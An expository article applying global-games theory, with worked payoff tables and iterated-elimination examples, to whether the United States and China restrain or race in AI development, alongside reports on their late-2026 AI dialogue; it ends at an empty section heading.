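# Global games: whether rivals with private, noisy evidence of danger restrain or race

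## Why can two rivals that fear the same danger still fail to hold back?

A global game models a situation in which people want to match one another's choices, but each has slightly different and slightly inaccurate information about the facts. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later developed them and applied them to bank runs, currency crises and the pricing of debt, where a depositor or speculator acts largely on a guess about what the others will do. Two governments developing advanced AI may be in a similar position. Each may have evidence that the technology is dangerous and want to slow down, but still press ahead because it expects the other to do so.

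### A game with two choices

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) presents Carlsson and van Damme's simplest example as two investors deciding whether to put money into a project. Replacing "invest" with "restrain" and "do not invest" with "race" turns the example into a small model of two governments, A and B. To restrain is to hold back AI development, and to race is to press ahead. Each government chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

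| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| A races | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything the player cares about. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the danger level, and restraint brings a greater benefit when θ is higher. A government that restrains loses 1 if its rival races, and the other payoffs are measured in units of this loss. At θ = 0.4, for instance, the benefit of restraint is 40 per cent as large as the loss.

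A higher θ makes restraint more attractive even when the rival is racing. This makes sense if much of the danger comes from a government's own systems. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so a government can gain something by holding back alone.

A best reply is the choice that leaves a player best off, given what the other player does. A choice is dominant if it is the best reply to everything the other player might do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

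If θ is below 0, racing is dominant. At θ = −0.2, A gets −0.2 or −1.2 from restraint, depending on what B does, and 0 from racing either way. If θ is above 1, restraint is dominant. At θ = 1.3, A gets 1.3 or 0.3 from restraint, and both are better than the 0 from racing. These two ranges are the dominance regions, where each government's best choice does not depend on what the other does.

Between 0 and 1 everything turns on the rival. Take θ = 0.4. If B restrains, A gets 0.4 by restraining and 0 by racing, so A should restrain. If B races, A gets −0.6 by restraining and 0 by racing, so A should race. B faces the same numbers. Both restraining is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Economists call such choices strategic complements, meaning that each becomes more attractive the more others make it. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each government picks at random and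 restrains with probability 1 − θ. It is fragile, and little hangs on it here.)

Both governments prefer joint restraint, which gives each a payoff of 0.4, to a joint race, which gives each 0. But if each expects the other to race, neither gains by stopping alone. This can happen even when neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff from restraint is θ − (1 − p), which is higher than the payoff from racing whenever p is greater than 1 − θ. At θ = 0.4, A has to think B is more than 60 per cent likely to restrain. At θ = 0.9, more than 10 per cent is enough. Greater danger reduces how much A has to trust B, but A needs some trust until θ reaches 1.

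### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the middle case a stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare, and a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to leave too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more famous model of failed cooperation, racing is the best reply whatever the rival does, even though both players would be better off if both restrained.

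The restrain/race table does not produce a prisoner's dilemma as it stands. Below θ = 0 both governments race, but they lose nothing by it, since joint restraint would pay each of them less than 0. The table leaves out any benefit that A gets simply from B's holding back. Suppose, then, that a government gains an extra 0.5 whenever its rival restrains, whichever choice it makes itself. The bonus comes either way, so it changes nobody's best reply. At θ = −0.2 the payoffs become:

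| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0.3, 0.3 | −1.2, 0.5 |
| A races | 0.5, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Racing now gives a government more than restraint does, whether its rival holds back (0.5 against 0.3) or races (0 against −1.2). Both governments therefore race and get 0, although joint restraint would have given each of them 0.3, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the bonus stays the same but θ rises to 0.4, joint restraint gives each government 0.9, while racing against a restrained rival gives only 0.5, so the game is a stag hunt again. The two games differ in whether a government that was certain its rival would hold back would rather hold back too or take the lead. The same two governments could be in either game, depending on how dangerous AI is or how dangerous they believe it to be.

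In a stag hunt, a government that becomes confident its rival will hold back has a reason to do the same, so inspections or other forms of reassurance might be enough. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each government does best by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Restraint then requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation in later dealings. New evidence of danger changes behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma only if it is bad enough to turn the game into a different one. In a stag hunt, much weaker evidence can lead a government to hold back, partly because it suggests that the rival is worried too.

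Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would be a stag hunt, which they call a "trust dilemma". Those who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman start from the same premises and derive three dangers of the race itself. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the advantage coming might attack data centres and chip factories to prevent it. The advantage would also require AI capabilities to grow extremely fast, which they think is when the theoretical risk of losing control is highest. Even if a state kept control, whoever ran the system would gain enormous domestic power. They conclude that a government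 that understood these dangers would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it believed others would. Because restraint therefore depends on trust, they propose a verification regime that would let each state check that the other was keeping to an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman say they assume the premises of the race without defending them, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is. A government might trust its own engineers to keep control and doubt that a rival would go to war over a data centre, and its leaders might not mind having more power at home. Such a government could still prefer to race ahead when its rival holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma would then describe the situation better.

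Observers of AI diplomacy report obstacles that could arise in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, write that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities. Distrust stops the hunters from cooperating in a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also have good reason to distrust each other. Wilkinson and colleagues also write that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. That sounds more like a government for which racing is the dominant strategy than one that lacks trust. In their view, China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained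 AI system. If they are right, verification would be hard to arrange even in a stag hunt.

### What each government knows about the other

The tables assume that both governments know θ exactly. Real governments have test results, incident reports and intelligence, all of it imperfect and much of it secret. In a global game, each player gets a private signal of the danger level that only it sees, equal to θ plus a random error of typical size σ (sigma). There may also be a public signal, such as a published report, that every player sees and knows the others have seen. Its error has typical size τ (tau).

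Suppose that A's testers measure the danger level θ as 0.2, and that B's testers, working in secret, also get 0.2. Their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and before testing both governments considered every danger level equally likely. Each government can be about 98 per cent sure that θ is above 0, which would make joint restraint better than a joint race. If they could see each other's results, they would find that they agree.

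But A has not seen B's reading and can only estimate it at around 0.2, give or take 0.14 (their two errors combined, or √2 times 0.1). That leaves about an 8 per cent chance that B's reading is below 0, in which case B would race. That risk alone need not make A race, since at 0.2 A has to be only 80 per cent sure that B will hold back. But A must also consider what B would do with a reading of, say, 0.05. B would then think the danger more likely real than not, but it would have to be 95 per cent sure of A's restraint, and it would see a 36 per cent chance that A's reading was below 0. So B would race at 0.05 or anything lower. A must therefore put the chance that B races at 14 per cent or more, and B can reason the same way about A.

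A has a belief about θ, a belief about what B believes based on its own reading, and a belief about what B thinks A's reading is. When each player wants to match the other, all of these levels of belief can affect the sensible choice. Morris and Shin, following Carlsson and van Damme, show that when players carry this reasoning to its end, only one outcome remains where the table had two.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the example, both governments are nearly certain that θ is above 0, but this is still far from common knowledge because each has to allow for a rival that saw something more reassuring. If both governments had seen the same reading of 0.2 together, each would know exactly what evidence the other had. They would judge the danger to be the same as before (leaving aside what two separate tests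 would add), but neither would worry that its rival had a negative reading. There would again be two equilibria, one of them joint restraint.

Morris and Shin use this distinction to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker announces something everybody already knew. The announcement may carry little news about the economy, but each trader learns from it that the others have heard it too. A trader who cares about the others' reactions can rationally respond to that.

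### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed on a new dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, as the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. At the time, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

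In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to let the US and China share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents while they went on competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

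Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control. But Trump also told NBC News that he and Xi both saw guardrails as positive, at least at a minimal level, though they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. And Xi's speech to the summit, printed in People's Daily Online's *Full text* (2026), also described AI as an engine of growth and called for its "broad application".

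The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding limits how armies may use AI but lets both countries build more capable systems as fast as they like, so it is not restraint as defined in the table.

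Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would talk and act like this whatever it expected its rival to do, and so would a government in a stag hunt that expected its rival to race. Such statements are therefore weak evidence of which game the two countries are in.

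## How does a little private noise leave only one outcome?

The two governments that measured the danger level at 0.2 will both race if they follow their reasoning through. If they had both measured it at 0.6, the same reasoning would lead them both to restrain. The only rule consistent with this reasoning is to restrain after a private signal above 0.5 and race after a signal below it.

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proves the general result for two players with two choices each. As the noise vanishes, eliminating bad choices leaves only the risk-dominant outcome. In a symmetric game, this is the outcome where both players make the choice that is best if the rival is equally likely to do either thing. Morris and Shin work through the proof for the payoffs in the restrain/race table, where it needs little more than the normal curve.

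### What A can infer about B

The set-up is the same as in the example with readings of 0.2: independent, normally distributed errors of size σ, and no prior leaning towards any danger level. (No proper probability distribution is flat over an infinite line, but the proof uses only the beliefs that a government holds after seeing its signal, and those are well defined.)

If A's signal is x, A's best estimate of θ is x, give or take σ, and its best estimate of B's signal is also x, give or take √2σ.

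Suppose B follows a threshold strategy, restraining if its signal is above k and racing if it is below. A then thinks B will race with probability Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. A's expected payoff from restraint is its estimate of the danger minus this probability, or

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

Racing has a payoff of 0, so A should restrain whenever the expression is positive. A higher signal favors restraint because it raises A's estimate of the danger and makes it less likely that B's signal was below k.

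### A threshold of one half

Suppose A's signal x equals B's threshold k. B's signal is then as likely to be above k as below it, so A assigns probability 1/2 to B restraining. This holds for every k and every size of error. A's expected payoff from restraint is therefore k − 1/2.

If both governments use the same threshold, a government whose signal is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between its two choices. If it strictly preferred restraint, it would also prefer restraint at slightly lower signals, and the threshold would be in the wrong place. So k − 1/2 = 0, and k = 1/2.

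Suppose σ = 0.1 and the rival restrains when its signal is above 1/2 and races when it is below. A government that sees 0.55 estimates a 36 per cent chance that the rival will race and expects a payoff of 0.19 from restraint, so it restrains. A government that sees 0.45 estimates a 64 per cent chance and expects −0.19 from restraint, so it races. In both cases the government does best by following the same rule as its rival, so the rule is an equilibrium.

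That leaves open whether there are other equilibria, in which the two governments use different thresholds or stranger rules, such as restraining between 0.3 and 0.4 and racing between 0.6 and 0.7. Iterated elimination rules out all of these at once.

### Striking out everything else

In the first round, no matter what its rival does, a government restrains if its signal is above 1, because it then expects θ to be above 1, and races if its signal is below 0. This round does not determine what a government does if its signal is between 0 and 1.

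In the second round, A can rely on B to restrain at any signal above 1. A doesn't know what B does at lower signals, so it considers the worst case for restraint, in which B races at every signal below 1. Suppose A has seen 0.9 and σ is 0.1. The chance that B's signal is below 1 is 76 per cent, so A expects 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14 from restraint. If B restrains at some signals below 1, A can only expect more, so A restrains at 0.9. At a signal of 0.8, the worst-case chance that B races is 92 per cent and A would expect to lose 0.12 by restraining, so it can't yet rule out racing.

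Morris and Shin write b(k) for the signal at which a government breaks even against a rival with threshold k. It is the x that solves

x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

For k = 1 and σ = 0.1, the solution is about 0.852. In the third round, each government knows that the other restrains above 0.852, so the worst case is a rival that races at any signal below that. The break-even signal therefore drops to b(0.852), about 0.755. A now restrains at a signal of 0.8, which left it undecided a round earlier.

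The elimination also works upwards from 0. The best case for restraint is a rival that restrains at every signal above 0, but even then a government with a signal below 0.148 should race. The cutoffs from below mirror those from above because gains and losses are symmetric around 1/2.

| Round | Must race below | Must restrain above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
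| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 7 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| 8 | 0.445 | 0.555 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the third round, the two governments with readings of 0.2 have to race. Each round removes between a quarter and a third of the bounds' remaining distance to 1/2, and by the fourteenth round both are within 0.01 of it.

Both bounds converge to 1/2. The upper bound falls in every round but never drops below 1/2, so it must settle at a value k that another round would leave unchanged, where b(k) = k. Putting x = k into the equation shows that the only solution is k = Φ(0) = 1/2. The lower bound rises to 1/2 by the same argument. Under any surviving strategy, a player therefore restrains when the signal is above 1/2 and races when it is below, and can do either only when it is exactly 1/2. Elimination never removes an equilibrium strategy, so there is only one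 equilibrium.

We can also see more quickly why two different thresholds, say 0.4 and 0.6, can't both be equilibria. A government whose signal is exactly at the common threshold thinks its rival is equally likely to restrain or race, whichever threshold they share. But the danger is greater at 0.6 than at 0.4, so restraint is worth more there, and the government can't be indifferent between restraining and racing at both thresholds, as equilibrium would require.

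The proof singles out one rule, but two governments that follow it can still act differently. If θ is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, each government has an 84 per cent chance of getting a signal above 1/2 and therefore restraining. Both restrain about 71 per cent of the time, and both race about 3 per cent of the time. In the remaining 27 per cent or so, one restrains alone and gets −0.4. If σ is 0.01, mismatches at this danger level almost never happen.

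### How signals that nobody saw can decide the matter

Suppose both governments see a signal of 0.4, again with σ = 0.1. A thinks there is only about a 0.2 per cent chance that B saw a signal below 0, where racing is dominant. Yet the elimination starts from signals below 0, and by the seventh round it leaves racing as A's only option.

If A's signal is 0.4, it has to allow for B having a signal of 0.3, and a government with a signal of 0.3 has to allow for a rival at 0.2. A government at 0.1 would see a 24 per cent chance that its rival's signal was below 0, where the rival is sure to race. Restraint at 0.1 is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 90 per cent likely to hold back, so the government races. That makes restraint too risky at 0.2, and so on up to 0.4. A's choice at 0.4 therefore depends on what governments would do at lower signals, even if neither government received them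 and A is nearly certain that B did not get the lowest.

In a companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) illustrate the argument with Rousseau's hunters. Each hunter makes an imperfect estimate of how many hares are in the forest. If hares are plentiful, hunting them beats waiting for the stag whatever the others do. (Plentiful hares correspond to a low danger level; the value of the hares is 1 − θ in the notation of the restrain/race table.) A hunter who sees few hares may still leave his post, because another hunter may think that a third may think that somebody has seen a great many. Van Damme and Carlsson write that the extreme cases exert a "remote influence" on the moderate ones. They trace this influence to the lack of common knowledge, which means that a player can't decide what to do at one observation without working out what to do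 at very different observations.

Reassurance spreads the same way as fear. A government with a signal of 0.6 restrains partly because a rival with a signal of 0.7 would restrain, and that rival would do so partly because restraint is dominant for signals above 1. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) calls this process contagion, in which players with extreme signals "infect" those with nearby signals. The contagion spreads inward from both ends and meets at 1/2.

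More precise measurements confirming 0.4 would not help either government. Their race is an example of how a small doubt about an opponent can have large effects, a pattern van Damme has linked to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attack.

### Why better tests do not bring back the second outcome

The second equilibrium between 0 and 1 does not reappear even as the governments' tests improve and σ shrinks towards zero.

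When σ is smaller, each round of elimination moves the bounds less. With σ at 0.01, the second round lowers the upper bound from 1 to only 0.973, compared with 0.852 when σ is 0.1. Coming within 0.01 of 1/2 takes a little over a hundred rounds instead of fourteen. The bounds still converge to 1/2, because the equation b(k) = k has the same solution for any σ above zero.

If σ is exactly zero, the best reply to a rival with a threshold of 0.8 is also 0.8. The same is true of every other threshold between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If σ is 0.01, the best reply to 0.8 is about 0.789, the rival's best reply to that is lower again, and the replies continue to fall toward 1/2. Morris and Shin graph each player's best threshold against the other's. Without noise, the line runs along the diagonal from 0 to 1. Any noise tilts the line so that it crosses the diagonal only at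 1/2, which is then the only equilibrium.

A government with better tests knows more about θ, but it still doesn't know whether its own reading is higher or lower than its rival's. Similarly, two people who measure the same table to a thousandth of a millimetre don't know whose number is larger. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016) use the term "rank belief" for the probability a player assigns to its own reading being higher than its opponent's. They argue that global games have unique outcomes because the players are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on. In the restrain/race game the rank belief is always 1/2, however small σ is.

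Precise private evidence falls short of common knowledge. Suppose both governments receive a signal of 0.4, σ is 0.01, and "sure" means at least 99 per cent certain. Each government is sure that θ is above 0.2, and sure that the other is sure of it. By Morris and Shin's formula, this chain holds for six levels, or for 61 if σ is 0.001. If it were common knowledge that θ is above 0.2, joint restraint would be an equilibrium. Without common knowledge, both governments race, because 0.4 is below the cutoff of 1/2.

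The chain always breaks because a government needs stronger evidence to be sure that its rival is sure than to be sure itself. With σ at 0.01, a government needs a signal of at least 0.223 to be sure that θ is above 0.2. To be sure that its rival has such a signal, it needs one about 0.033 higher, and each further level adds another 0.033. An endless chain would need an infinitely high signal. Shrinking σ makes the steps smaller and the chain longer, but the chain still ends. Morris and Shin show that this is true even if "sure" means only 51 per cent certain.

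### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an earlier example. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. There is no measurement error, but the messages they exchange about the game can get lost.

The story carries over to the restrain/race table if the danger level is either −0.2, with a 51 per cent chance, or 0.4, with a 49 per cent chance. These chances come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only A learns which level it is. If it is −0.2, the computers send no messages. If it is 0.4, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's, B's automatically sends a confirmation, A's confirms that, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each government then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses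 whether to restrain or race.

On average the computers send about a hundred messages. After such an exchange both governments know the danger level is 0.4, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. Joint restraint would give each government 0.4. Yet they both race, as they would have if A's first message had never arrived.

If the danger level is −0.2, A sends no message and races. If B receives no message, it is 99 per cent sure that the danger level is −0.2, so it races too. If A has sent one message and had no reply, it knows that the danger level is 0.4, but not whether its message got lost or the message arrived and B's confirmation got lost. The first had a 1 per cent chance and the second had a chance of 1 per cent of 99 per cent, so A is 50.3 per cent sure that its own message got lost, in which case B races. A's expected gain from restraint is therefore at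 most 0.4 − 0.503, which is negative, so A races. B is in the same position if it has confirmed one message and heard nothing more. It is 50.3 per cent sure that its confirmation got lost, in which case A races, so B races too. The same argument repeats for any number of messages.

In the global game, a government at the threshold thinks there is an even chance that its rival's signal is lower, while here each government thinks it slightly more likely than not that its rival is one message behind. In both games, an even chance that the rival races is too high for restraint to be worthwhile when the danger level is 0.4, so racing in one case leads to racing in the next. If the higher danger level were 0.6 instead, an even chance would be acceptable and the argument would stop at its third step. The governments could then restrain whenever the first message got through. They could also still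 both race whatever happened, because this version has no danger level at which restraint is dominant.

A natural objection to Rubinstein's result is that governments would not communicate like his machines, which automatically confirm each message until the line fails. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together. He says only that it "may be robust" when the players choose whether to communicate.

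### What the proof assumes

Every round of the argument relies on strategic complements. A can treat "B races at every signal where it still might" as the worst case only because B's racing always makes restraint less attractive to A. In a game with two players and two choices each, this condition holds automatically whenever there are two stable equilibria. Governments have more than two options, however, such as capping the size of training runs or delaying a release. Morris and Shin report that Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to many players and many ordered choices, provided that more restraint by one always makes more restraint attractive to the others. When the noise has several dimensions, uniqueness can fail. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* cites a 2025 theorem by Veiel for two players with many actions, under which this can happen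 if a sequence of improving replies leads back to where it started, because contagion then cycles without settling on one outcome.

The proof also needs dominance regions at both ends. They can be very unlikely, but if it were common knowledge that θ lay between 0 and 1, the elimination could not begin. Restraint depends on the upper region. If no danger level, however high, would make a government hold back alone, the elimination from below would still force both governments to race at low signals, but nothing would force them to restrain at high ones, and racing at every signal would be an equilibrium. Two governments with readings of 0.7 are bound to restrain only because each thinks that some evidence would make its rival hold back alone.

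The signals have to be correlated, which they are because both measure the same θ. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with a version closer to Rousseau's text, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare. For AI, suppose both governments know that θ is 0.4, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a domestic reason to race whatever the other does. If B otherwise restrains, A sees a 95 per cent chance of restraint, well above the 60 per cent it needs. Joint restraint and a joint race are then both equilibria, and both remain because A learns nothing about B's situation from its own. In the global game, a low reading is evidence that the rival's reading is also low. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two versions has to depend on the context. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is looks correlated, since both governments are studying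 much the same technology. Uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics may be closer to the independent kind, and there the case for a single outcome is much weaker.

Finally, both governments know the size and shape of the errors, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Morris and Shin admit that this assumption is hard to defend literally, since the purpose was to avoid assuming common knowledge of θ. They treat the noise as a convenient way to generate a realistic set of beliefs about beliefs. They prove that the threshold is the same whatever the shape of the errors if all danger levels are equally likely beforehand and each government's payoffs depend directly on its own signal. If some danger levels are more likely than others, the threshold is still close to 1/2 when σ is small enough, because a government with precise evidence has to consider only a narrow range of danger levels,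 which were all about equally likely beforehand.

The even chance of being above or below the rival affects where the threshold falls. Suppose each government believes that the other's testers read the danger 0.1 too low, and each knows that the other believes this. With σ at 0.1, a government at the common threshold would give its rival a 76 per cent chance of racing. There would still be only one threshold, but it would rise to 0.76, so governments would race at some danger levels where they would otherwise have held back.

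The elimination also assumes that the governments are rational, that each knows the other is, and that they can follow the argument for as many rounds as necessary. Strzalecki shows that if players reason only to a limited depth, as in several standard models of how people think in games, the distant layers of belief that determine the outcome of the electronic mail game no longer affect what they do. In the restrain/race game, three rounds of reasoning determine the choice for every signal outside the range from 0.245 to 0.755 when σ is 0.1, but only for signals below about 0.05 or above about 0.95 when σ is 0.01. The result therefore requires more rounds of reasoning when the evidence is more precise.

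Morris and Shin reply that nobody has to reason this way, since a player who treats the rival as equally likely to race or hold back will make the same choices. But a government that stopped reasoning after three rounds would have no reason to think those choices equally likely. With readings of 0.4 and a σ of 0.01, two such governments could both hold back if they trusted each other, and they would get the 0.4 that more thorough reasoners give up.

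## Which outcome is selected, and is it the better one?

In the restrain/race table, joint restraint gives both governments more than a joint race at any danger level above 0, but by the elimination argument they restrain only above 1/2. Between 0 and 1/2, two governments with precise private evidence both race and get 0, although joint restraint would have given each up to 0.5. Morris and Shin draw "strong negative conclusions" about efficiency from results of this kind. They treat the single outcome as a benchmark for players who meet once and have no institutions to help them, and expect that repeated dealings or institutions would often let players do better.

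### Risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988. In a symmetric game with two players, it depends on which of two mistakes loses more. At θ = 0.4, a government that races while its rival restrains misses out on 0.4, and a government that restrains while its rival races loses 0.6. The second loss is larger, so racing is the better choice if the rival is equally likely to do either, which makes it risk-dominant. The two losses are equal at θ = 1/2.

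How good the joint outcomes are for the two governments matters only so far as it affects what a government loses by each mistake. Suppose again that each government gains an extra 0.5 whenever its rival restrains, whatever it does itself. Joint restraint is now better than a joint race at any danger level above −0.5. But the bonus does not change the loss from either mistake, so the threshold stays at 1/2, as it would even if the bonus were 10. Each government ignores the good that its restraint does the other, so that benefit does not affect which outcome is selected.

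The size of the loss from restraining alone affects whether governments restrain. If it were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and two governments with readings of 0.4 would restrain. When their evidence is precise, governments nearly always make the same choice, so they almost never suffer this loss at either size. A smaller loss still helps because each government fears it less and knows that its rival also fears it less.

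By the same logic, a safety measure can leave both governments worse off. Suppose better defences against accidents raise the payoff from racing by 0.2, whatever the rival does. The threshold rises to 0.7. At a danger level of 0.6, the governments would have restrained and received 0.6 each, but now they race and receive 0.2 each. Morris and Shin find a similar effect in a model of debt. Collateral protects lenders if the borrower fails, but it also makes them quicker to withdraw their money, so the borrower fails more often. When there is little collateral, adding more can reduce the value of the debt.

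### Treating every share as equally likely

With more than two governments, the assumption that a rival is equally likely to restrain or race needs a more general form. Morris and Shin propose that each government estimates the danger from its own signal, assumes that every possible share of the others restraining is equally likely, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. They call this belief about the others Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who suggested treating unknown events as equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them.

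In this model, a government whose reading is exactly at the common threshold considers every possible number of other governments restraining equally likely. Suppose ten governments test the danger, with independent errors from the same distribution and no danger level more likely than another beforehand. A government can't infer from its own reading how that reading ranks among the ten. All ten ranks are equally likely, so the number of other governments with higher readings is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If the government's own reading is exactly at the threshold, the governments with higher readings are the ones that restrain.

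With a very large number of governments and normally distributed errors, the share of governments with signals above x at danger level θ is 1 − Φ((x − θ)/σ). This share is below some number z whenever θ is below x − σΦ⁻¹(1 − z), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A government with signal x therefore thinks the probability that the share is below z is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − z)), which equals z whatever the size of the errors. For example, it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that fewer than a tenth of the others have higher signals, and a 50 per cent chance that fewer than half do.

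Away from the threshold, Laplacian beliefs are wrong. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, a government with a signal of 0.55 should put the chance that its rival will race at 36 per cent. Under the Laplacian procedure it assumes 50 per cent, but it restrains with either estimate. Morris and Shin admit that the reasoning "sounds very suspicious game theoretically", but the procedure gives the right choice at every signal as long as greater danger always makes restraint more attractive.

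If the loss from restraining is proportional to the share of the others that race, the threshold is still 1/2 for any number of governments, because that share averages one half. Suppose instead that a government that restrains loses 1 unless every other government restrains too. Among ten governments, the Laplacian chance that all nine others restrain is 1/10, so restraint requires a danger level above 0.9. With three governments the threshold is 2/3. If a single partner is enough to prevent the loss, the threshold among ten governments falls to 0.1, because the chance of having no partner is also 1/10. Adding members therefore makes an agreement harder to reach if one defector can ruin it, but easier if any two members are enough to make it work.

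### A cautious leader and a reluctant follower

Real rivals usually differ, so let p₁ be the lowest probability of B's restraint at which A is willing to restrain, and let p₂ be the same for B. In the original table, both equal 1 − θ. Joint restraint is risk-dominant if p₁ + p₂ is below 1, and a joint race is risk-dominant if the sum is above 1. Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem also covers unequal players, so the risk-dominant outcome is again the only one left as the noise vanishes.

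Suppose B has the payoffs in the original table, but A would lose only 0.57 by restraining alone, perhaps because its laboratories have a comfortable lead. At θ = 0.4, A is willing to restrain if B is at least 30 per cent likely to do so, while B's threshold is 60 per cent. The two thresholds sum to 0.9, so both restrain. Two governments like B would have raced at this danger level, so the change in A's payoffs is enough to change B's choice.

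A's threshold is slightly lower than B's. If σ is 0.01, A restrains at signals above about 0.362 and B at signals above about 0.367. The gap is only half the size of a typical signal error, but it changes how likely each thinks the other is to restrain. When B's signal is exactly at its threshold, B sees a 63 per cent chance that A is restraining, while A at its own threshold sees only a 37 per cent chance that B is. In each case, this is the minimum chance the rival needs to restrain at that level of danger.

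The two chances add up to 1 because both governments are judging the same gap between their thresholds. The further A's threshold is below B's, the more confident B is that A will restrain, and the less confident A is that B will. At their thresholds, A's chance must equal p₁ and B's must equal p₂, so p₁ and p₂ must also add up to 1 there. When the errors are tiny, both thresholds are close to a single danger level, here about 0.364.

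A government reluctant to hold back can also lead a cautious one to race. If B needed 80 per cent instead of 60, the two requirements would add up to 1.1 and both governments would race, even though A needed only a 30 per cent chance that B would hold back. The rule applies only when both requirements are between 0 and 1. If B would race even when certain that A was holding back, A's caution could not change B's mind. Within that range, lowering A's requirement by 0.1 does as much for joint restraint as lowering B's by 0.1, so a mediator might as well work on whichever government is easier to reassure.

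The rule also applies to larger groups, but is much more demanding there. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) analyses a game in which each player contributes to a joint product and the smallest contribution determines the output. For governments, this corresponds to an agreement that brings a benefit only if everyone keeps to it. Each government's requirement is what it gives up by restraining, divided by the benefit it would get if all restrained. The governments restrain if their ratios add up to less than 1, and race if the total is more than 1.

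If a third government that needs only 20 per cent joins the two that needed 30 and 60 per cent, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and all three race. Each percentage is now the chance a government needs that all the others will restrain. The third government is the most willing of the three to restrain, but adding it still breaks the agreement because the other two now have one more government to worry about.

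### What decides a currency crisis

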